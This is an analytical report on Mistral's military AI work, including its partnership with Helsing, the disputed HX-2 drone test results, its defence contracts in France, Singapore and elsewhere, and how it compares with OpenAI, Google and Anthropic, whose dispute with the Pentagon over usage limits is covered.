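On 19 January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had paused further orders for the HX-2. According to European Pravda's summary, *Media: Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026), Bloomberg's sources said that the drones had trouble taking off in frontline tests and lacked some of the AI components for autonomous control. Bloomberg had also seen a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025. According to the Kyiv Post's account of it, only 25% of the drones managed to launch in tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. Of the roughly 2,000 HF-1 drones, an earlier model, that Helsing had delivered, about 40%, or some 800, were still unused in Ukraine's stores.

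The newspaper Die Welt also investigated. Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate* reports that the newspaper put the hit rate at 35.7% and blamed unstable video, limited ability to pick out targets and awkward touch controls more than Russian air defences. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed the failed launches on the catapult, a mechanical part that Helsing can fix without AI. Missing autonomy software would be more serious for Helsing, which sells itself on AI, and closer to what the Mistral partnership is supposed to improve.

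Helsing (2026) rejected the story the same day. The company said that more than six Ukrainian units wanted the HX-2, that the unit which tested it had asked for over 1,000 more, and that Ukraine had approved it for frontline use. It also claimed hit rates at or close to 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Helsing did not mention the launch rate or the missing components in its statement. Both sides' numbers could be right. If 25 out of 100 drones take off and all 25 hit, the hit rate among those launched is 100%, but the army gets only 25 hits from 100 drones.

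DW's reporters saw some of this near Pokrovsk. The motor failed to start on the first attempt. The drone took off on the second, but the crew abandoned the flight when clouds made navigation difficult. On the next mission, without the reporters, the crew hit a truck, and they later showed the reporters a video of it. The unit's senior sergeant, Oleksandr Karpyuk, wanted to keep using the HX-2. He said the HF-1 had also started badly but hit more than half of its targets in the area after Helsing acted on the soldiers' feedback.

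Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had not yet flown often enough at the front for a fundamental assessment of its performance. This is hard to reconcile with its January statement that the frontline tests were successful and the results documented. By October, Rozouvan's industry source was speaking of thousands of missions, and Helsing was claiming a "100% strike rate" in three weeks of trials in Portugal, including against moving targets and with satellite navigation jammed. The drone has probably improved since the first tests, but it is hard to say how much because the favourable figures come from Helsing.

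Germany went ahead with the purchase despite the reports. Two days after Bloomberg's story, Table.Media's *Helsing drones* (2026) reported that the members of parliament responsible for defence saw no risk to the purchase. On 25 February the Bundestag's budget committee approved initial contracts worth a total of about €540m for Helsing and a competitor, Stark Defence. According to Defence Industry Europe's *German parliament approves €540 million loitering munition systems procurement*, the wider plan had totalled €4.4bn. The committee capped it at €1bn per supplier and told the ministry to report back before buying more.

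The Greens and the Left criticised the deal, but Connor and Shelton (2026) say in *Germany news* that their main objection was to the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. Before the vote, IMI (2026), a German anti-militarist institute, had complained that the country was about to buy attack drones for the first time with hardly any political debate, and that the public was discussing only whether they worked. The arguments in parliament partly support this complaint, as problems with a faulty catapult or an unpopular shareholder are easier to fix than an objection to the weapon itself.

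In November 2026 the HX-2 passed live-fire trials with the German armed forces. Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, reported that the procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rate. The trials covered only the approach to the target and the warhead's effect, so they do not settle the dispute about launches. According to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026), Germany plans to start equipping its brigade in Lithuania with the drone in 2027, but the drone has not yet completed qualification, and the firm orders so far cover only that stage.

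### The Pope's encyclical and Mensch's reply

Mistral came under moral criticism in May 2026, though not by name. On 25 May Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching. According to The Next Web's *Mistral's Arthur Mensch directly rebuts Pope Leo on AI in warfare* (2026), the encyclical calls for the disarmament of AI. Leo wants decisions by autonomous weapons to be traceable, people to keep meaningful control over lethal force, and international rules to slow the arms race.

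The Next Web also says the Pope rejects the theory of just war, the traditional Christian account of when war is permissible, but paragraph 192 of the encyclical is more careful. Leo calls the theory "now outdated" and complains that it has too often served to justify any kind of war, but "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". The encyclical does not ask a country under attack to give up its defence. *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?*, published by Catholic Moral Theology, argues that the encyclical itself still uses just-war criteria to judge new technology, as do the philosophers Gregory Reichberg and Edward Feser.

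Three days later, reporters asked Arthur Mensch about the Pope's criticism. He said that "we're all for peace" but that Europe's adversaries were using AI, and that as long as they were a threat, "we do need to have our own capabilities" (Howcroft, 2026, *Mistral defends AI use in warfare, rebuts Pope criticism*). The same day, he also argued that governments, not suppliers, should decide how armed forces use AI.

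The two positions overlap more than the headlines suggest. Both allow self-defence. Mensch's quoted reply does not oppose traceable decisions or human control, and an international agreement that also bound Europe's adversaries would remove much of his reason for building weapons. The Next Web adds that both men reject offensive use, but Mensch does not say this in the words quoted.

Mensch and Pope Leo disagree about what Europe should do while no such agreement exists. Mensch considers adversaries' use of AI reason enough to develop it. Leo wants to slow the arms race, which will continue as long as each side reasons as Mensch does. Mensch has the stronger point about the immediate danger, because Russia would be unlikely to stop if Europe did. But his answer shows only that Europe needs some military AI. The Pope's conditions concern the difference between software that helps a crew shoot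 down incoming drones and a weapon that chooses its own targets, which Mensch's answer does not address.

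## How the deal fits the move of AI developers into military work

By the time Mistral and Helsing announced their partnership, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google had either taken up military work or dropped rules against it. Mistral has since built a sizeable defence business. According to AFP, defence brought in 10–15% of its revenue in May 2026, and the company had active contracts with the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg. Most of the publicly known work is software for offices and headquarters, whereas the Helsing deal aims to put models on military machines.

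### Mistral's contracts after February 2025

Mistral signed its next military agreement on 4 March 2025, 22 days after the Helsing announcement, with AMIAD, the defence AI agency that the French armed forces ministry set up in 2024. Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025) describes research on robotics, automation, multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) and models embedded in equipment. The agreement also covers turning some of Mistral's technology into products for French defence. The research themes are close to what a VLA needs, though there is no sign that AMIAD and Helsing share any work. When Mistral (2026) described the collaboration a year later, it repeated the research themes and reported no results.

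The memorandum led to a three-year framework agreement. The ministry notified Mistral of it on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026. Marchandon reported in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* that it covers the armed forces and affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service. Mistral said it would run its models on France's own infrastructure and train them further on defence data. The ministry did not disclose the agreement's value. A framework agreement usually sets the terms for later orders, so it is weak evidence of how much France has bought.

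Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* expects the army to use the tools for staff work, such as summarising intelligence notes, translating manuals and searching maintenance records, rather than for "automating lethal action". That is plausible, but the article says its examples are partly inferred from Mistral's product range. The agreement also covers models, and Mistral's ban on military uses does not generally apply to models on a customer's own computers.

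Less is known about Luxembourg's military work with Mistral. The Luxembourg government's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025) mentions a contract between the defence minister and Mistral to bring AI tools into the armed forces' work, as part of a wider agreement on public services.

Singapore's work comes closest to the Helsing deal. Its Defence Science and Technology Agency announced a first collaboration with Mistral in 2025. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, the two have since agreed to research AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps, and to adapt vision-language models for drone navigation. The agency contributes operational data and Mistral its models. The announcement does not mention weapons. In practice, a vision-language model can differ little from a vision-language-action (VLA) model, because it can mark a point in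 the camera image and leave ordinary software to fly the drone there, much as Mistral's civilian navigation model does.

In May 2026 Mistral also signed a five-year partnership with Airbus, which makes both military and civilian aircraft. Airbus (2026) named two defence uses, cyber investigation and a coding assistant. It is only exploring object recognition on board aircraft and spacecraft, which it presents as an aid to flight safety and awareness of the surroundings. The agreement lets Airbus influence Mistral's product plans. In November La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026) reported that the companies had extended their cooperation to cybersecurity.

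### Headquarters software and models on board

Arthur Mensch told AFP that Mistral's agent platform, which gathers data from many sources, is "very useful in a military headquarters" and for coordinating tactics on the battlefield. AFP added that Mistral's smaller models could go into drones or weapons. The table groups the known agreements by these two uses.

| Partner | Office or headquarters | On a machine |
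|---|---|---|
| Helsing | none announced | VLAs for defence platforms |
| AMIAD and the French ministry | models, assistants and document tools | research on robotics and on-board models |
| Luxembourg | AI tools for the armed forces | none announced |
| Singapore | research on AI agents | research on drone navigation |
| Airbus | cyber investigation, coding | exploring object recognition |

An officer can check a doubtful summary from a headquarters tool before acting on it, while a drone model's steering commands are carried out without anyone checking them. Headquarters software can still get people killed, for example if it labels a school as a barracks and the officer in charge doesn't check.

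Everything in the right-hand column is research, exploration or an announced aim. The 10–15% of revenue probably comes mostly from headquarters and office software, although Mistral has not published a breakdown.

Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, lists three uses of Mistral's AI in the French forces: drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and "piloter" Pendragon, a robot unit. The French verb can mean steering the robots or managing the unit. If it means steering, Mistral's models already do a job much like the one planned with Helsing.

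### Arcadia and the plan for Kyiv

Mistral's most prominent military project is Arcadia, a French command system it is developing with Thales, Safran and Airbus. France presents Arcadia as an alternative to Palantir's Maven, an American system that NATO began using in 2025. Maven combines large amounts of battlefield data to speed up decisions and help identify targets. Like Maven, Arcadia is software for headquarters, but it will influence whom an army attacks if it does the same job.

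*NATO drills* (Rommen, 2026) reports that Arcadia links command posts to servers in the field through a mesh network, so if part of the network fails, the rest can keep working. Maven is more centralised. France had already tested Arcadia at home and in Romania, and planned to test it at a NATO exercise in Poland in June 2026. General Patrick Justel, the French army's deputy chief of staff, said European partners had told him they chose Maven because they had no alternative. *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the French forces showed Arcadia to the press on 29 September and would not put it into service before the end of 2027.

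In October 2026, La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* reported that France had failed to win EU funding for Arcadia, which was for the time being "deemed too typically French". A Dutch or Polish general might see little difference between depending on Paris and depending on Washington. The Helsing deal at least avoids this objection, because it is between a French company and a German one.

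Mistral is also looking for data from the war in Ukraine. Intelligence Online's *Mistral AI avance ses pions à Kiev pour bâtir une alternative européenne* (June 2026) reported that the company would send a team to Kyiv, with the support of the French defence mission, to work with a Ukrainian centre for defence technology. The company wanted access to Ukraine's Delta system and the combat data in it. Such data could help drone models handle unfamiliar scenes, one of their main weaknesses. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the team has arrived or that Ukraine has granted access.

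### The American developers moved first

The main steps came within about eighteen months:

- 10 January 2024: OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policy. It kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons.
- 4 November 2024: Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors, as an exception to its usual ban on military use.
- 7 November 2024: Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business announced that they would offer Anthropic's model, Claude, to American intelligence and defence agencies.
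- 4 December 2024: OpenAI and Anduril, an American company that makes drones and other weapons, agreed to work together on defences against drones.
- 4 February 2025: Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms.
- 10 February 2025: Mistral and Helsing announced their partnership.
- June and July 2025: the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200m each, first to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

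Google's change came only six days before the Helsing announcement, so it is unlikely to have prompted the deal. But the companies explained their decisions in similar terms. Google's executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and Mensch and Helsing's Gundbert Scherf spoke of European leadership.

OpenAI's deal with Anduril is the closest American parallel, since it also paired a developer of language models with a young weapons company. Its stated purpose was narrower: to help operators detect, assess and respond to incoming drones, which is mainly a defensive task. Mistral and Helsing stated no such limit, and their vision-language-action models could in principle steer an attacking drone as well as a defending one.

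In September 2025 Meta extended military access to Llama to several allies, including France and Germany, which complicates the case for European suppliers. Meta cannot switch off a copy that an army has downloaded. An American model can therefore give a European army much of the control that Mistral offers, though the army would still depend on Meta to release the next version.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

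Anthropic's contract led to a dispute over who may limit how a model is used. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and negotiations failed.

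Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, but argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous ones. Helsing's HX-2 drone would probably have met that standard, because a pilot confirms the target before the drone attacks.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, noted that neither man cited a legal basis. Formal letters dated 3 March followed. The designation was the first of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). It restricts defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

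The Pentagon had made its two designations under separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider the continued use of Claude in its systems a security risk.

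A government might reasonably fear that a supplier would change a model during an operation the supplier disapproved of. But the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought another model. The designation went further by restricting what other companies could use.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that the law requires. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The ruling still stood when Morse's article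 appeared on 20 November.

The dispute makes Mistral's approach look attractive to a defence ministry. A ministry that runs a model on its own servers decides when to update it, and the supplier cannot change it remotely. Mensch promised customers "total sovereignty over weapons operation". But running the model this way also leaves Mistral with little power to stop a use it objects to.

### Protests at Google

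Google's staff influenced its military work, but their influence later faded. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published the principles that contained its weapons pledge. Project Maven continued without Google and led to the Palantir system that France now wants to replace.

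In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, and that summer it accepted a Pentagon contract. DeepMind staff have continued to protest, and AFP reported in 2026 that they objected to sales of their technology to Israel and the US military.

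No comparable protest at Mistral is publicly known. Google's staff could accuse the company of abandoning a written pledge, while Mistral's published ban never clearly covered models outside its own platform. Mistral is also much younger and smaller, and its employees may see European defence differently because there is a war on the continent. The absence of known protest does not show that they all agree with the company's choices.

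### Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compared

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified Pentagon work within a day of Trump's order against Anthropic. It published three limits, which prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned in March over the agreement.

| | Mistral | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
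|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military work | headquarters tools; research on models for drones and other platforms | defences against drones; classified Pentagon work | Pentagon contract; cloud services | intelligence and defence analysis |
| Published limits | military ban, but not for customers' own infrastructure | three limits on Pentagon use | general principles on human oversight and international law | no fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance |
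| Who decides on use | governments, according to Mensch | the Pentagon, within the agreed limits | unclear from public documents | the customer, except for the two limits |
| Opposition | criticism from outside; no known staff protest | some staff objections and a resignation | repeated staff protests | mainly the US government |

The developers' published limits on military use differ less than they appear to. Mistral's ban exempts most of the places where military use would happen. In the contract language OpenAI released, its limit on autonomous weapons applies where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon can change its policy. Anthropic asked for the clearest limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer.

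It is not publicly known whether Mistral's military contracts exclude fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Mensch's promise of "total sovereignty" suggests that they do not, but he was describing his general approach, not a particular contract.

The companies differ more in where the models run. OpenAI said it would provide its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, partly because devices in the field could be autonomous weapons. In the cloud, a developer can run its own safety software and may notice misuse. Mistral and Helsing want models for military platforms, where jamming makes a cloud connection unreliable. Mistral could still build limits into such a model before delivery, but it could not monitor how an army used the model in flight.
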